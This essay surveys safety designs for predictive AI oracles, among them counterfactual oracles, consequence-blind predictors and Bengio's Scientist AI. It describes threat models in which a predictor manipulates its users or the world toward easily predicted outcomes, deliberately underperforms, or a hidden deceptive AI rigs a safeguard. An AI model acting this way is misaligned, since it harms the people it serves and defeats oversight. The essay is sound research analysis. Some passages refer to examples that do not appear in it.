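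*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) describes a case with two self-fulfilling forecasts. If the predictor gives A an 80% chance, the chance becomes 80%, and if it gives A a 30% chance, the chance becomes 30%. The average log loss is 0.50 for the first forecast and 0.61 for the second, so a predictor that chose its forecast to minimise this loss would give 80%, whether or not A is good for anyone. A predictor that simply reported its estimate would not favour either forecast for its score. The paper suggests that training may favour the second kind of predictor, because working out which forecast scores best takes extra calculation that never improves the score on past data.

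A score-seeking predictor is dangerous because it would push the world toward whatever is easy to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate users. One limits how much information an answer can carry. The other, the counterfactual oracle, chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. A separate system occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on how well it predicts the world in those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this design as a causal graph of the actual world and its unread counterpart. No arrow leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle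 gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

Randomly erasing an oracle's answers before anyone reads them is a randomised experiment in which reading the answer is the treatment. A model that learns only from the erased cases learns P(Y | do(nobody reads the answer)), just as a prediction market that pays out only when a decision is made at random can estimate the decision's effect. These predictions are especially useful as warnings, because if the oracle predicts a shortage that will happen unless somebody is warned, its users can prevent it.

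Training only on hidden answers is slow and wasteful, since a developer who hides one answer in 100 gets one training example from every 100 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the simplified world that the AI uses for planning, so real users don't have to lose any.

Hudson and Treutlein raise further objections. When the first answer is erased, people who need one will rephrase the question and ask again, so erasure no longer guarantees that nobody reads a prediction. Several oracles can also undermine each other's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle to forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's published forecast, and the two forecasts settle only when both are self-fulfilling.

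### Committing to ignore the answer

Hubinger and colleagues consider a version that works through the prompt. A user could describe a world in which people ignored the predictor's output, but ignoring a powerful predictor is odd behaviour, so the model might infer that a deceptive AI had already taken control. They suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, produces a certain number. The user can then write in the prompt that this number came up, which uses the same idea as unblinding.

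How well the commitment works depends on how often a fair draw tells people to ignore the output. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden AI that would rig the generator to produce this result. If a fair draw produces it once in 1,000 times, a prompt reporting the result raises the probability of a rigged generator to 9%. If a fair draw produces it once in 10 times, the probability rises only to 0.1%, but people must then ignore a tenth of the model's answers.

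Hubinger and colleagues are still pessimistic about the method. A prompt can't establish that the generator was fair, and people in the imagined world who saw a very unlikely draw might suspect that they were in a simulation and change their behaviour. The model might also expect other predictors to forecast its answer and people to act on those forecasts, so its answer would still affect events. They conclude that the imagined world probably has to contain no powerful AI.

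### Predictors that ignore their own influence

A consequence-blind predictor, as Hudson and Treutlein define it, ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so each question has only one right answer. A counterfactual oracle, which predicts an imaginary world, need not be consequence-blind. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, who answers about a fictional world but may choose the answer that will impress friends. The oracle could likewise choose its answer for its effect on the real world, and using a counterfactual adds safety only to the extent that it prevents this.

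One suggestion is to predict a world in which a much simpler system, with a fixed set of probabilities, answers in the predictor's place. That world would be close to the real one and would not reward the search for self-fulfilling answers. A stronger option is to predict a world where nobody can build oracles. This also deals with several interacting oracles, but nobody knows how to train for it, because developers can't sample questions from such a world and check the answers. It would also be less useful. Alignment research might carry over from a world without AI, but advice on how to delay the deployment of AI would not.

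Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can define consequence-blindness completely, because a prediction can affect the world through other AIs or by changing which questions people ask next. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, raises the related worry that a predictor might give worse answers now to make later ones easier, even if its training data never changed. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game when a user chooses between actions based on their conditional forecasts. This removes the predictors' incentive to steer the user toward the more predictable action.

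### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that combines a world model, which proposes explanations for observations, with an inference machine, which estimates the probability of an answer given those explanations. Because the explanations are causal models, users can ask the machine about candidate causes. The system is meant to have no goals of its own.

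In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify that software should classify each record before the predictor is trained. A record is either a directly established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim. The claim itself becomes a latent variable whose probability the predictor must estimate. A user can then ask whether a claim is true, rather than what someone would write about it.

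This would give users the event conditional, which an ordinary prompt cannot express. As the chip example showed, it would not by itself bring them closer to the interventional conditional.

The interventions that the paper does require concern the predictor's own answers. With Q for the predictor's estimate and Q̃ for the answer that the system releases, the predictor must be able to answer questions of the form

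Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

An interventional question is about the probability of y, given x, if the system were to release the answer q. The released answer may change the predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones, which is the same requirement that upstream questions test. The condition x remains an observation. The authors suggest that developers could teach this distinction with examples written in do-notation and with small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes. Their causal models could in principle also define an imposed halt, but their formal language does not yet include do-statements, and they leave that work for later.

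A released forecast should also remain correct after its own effects:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Several values of q may satisfy this condition, or none may. In the paper's toy example, a number moves up or down at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the released forecast, limited to between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct once released. A separate program has to choose among such forecasts using criteria that people can inspect. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future.

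Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on what happened after the system released its answers. They call this consequence-invariance and define it as a symmetry in which swapping two futures that were equally probable beforehand does not change how training proceeds. In the toy example, a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally toward −5. It could still steer toward zero, because the symmetry leaves zero unchanged.

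They then prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were 1 in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. The theorem is reassuring only if there are good arguments that both the share and the factor are small. It also does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse or interactions between several predictors, so it does not answer Hudson and Treutlein's objection about competing oracles.

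The Scientist AI gets around the limit on interventional elicitation by checking candidates for good work instead of inferring a capable author from a title. A generator, which need not be trusted, proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates whether they are true. The predictor must be very accurate when good candidates are rare. If one candidate in a million is a real solution and the predictor wrongly approves one bad candidate in 1,000, only about 0.1% of the approved candidates will be real. If one candidate in 100 is a real solution, the figure is 91%, so the method still needs a generator that is good at the task.

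Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers about the effects of a forecast is an open problem. During training, they want to ask only what would happen if the predictor gave the answer q, for various values of q. For any one question, we can observe the result of at most one answer.

In his summary of an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Wiblin reports two broader criticisms, that the approach may not be technically solid in practice and that it may arrive too late because matching the leading AI systems is so expensive. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the same forum objected that a sufficiently powerful generator of hypotheses will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that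 errors in its world model could lead to something equivalent to persistent goals. The 2026 papers address part of this by having the predictor model its own answers as interventions, but they do not test whether a trained system would do so correctly.

*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's 2025 proposal does not explicitly define the scope of the world model, and argues that a system meant to veto harmful actions must forecast human society as well as the physical world. Most questions about halted factories also require both kinds of forecast, because the effects of a halt depend on what governments, firms and researchers do next. Yet Fornasiere and colleagues propose that the public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave. It would therefore refuse to predict what human researchers would write after 30 years without new chips.
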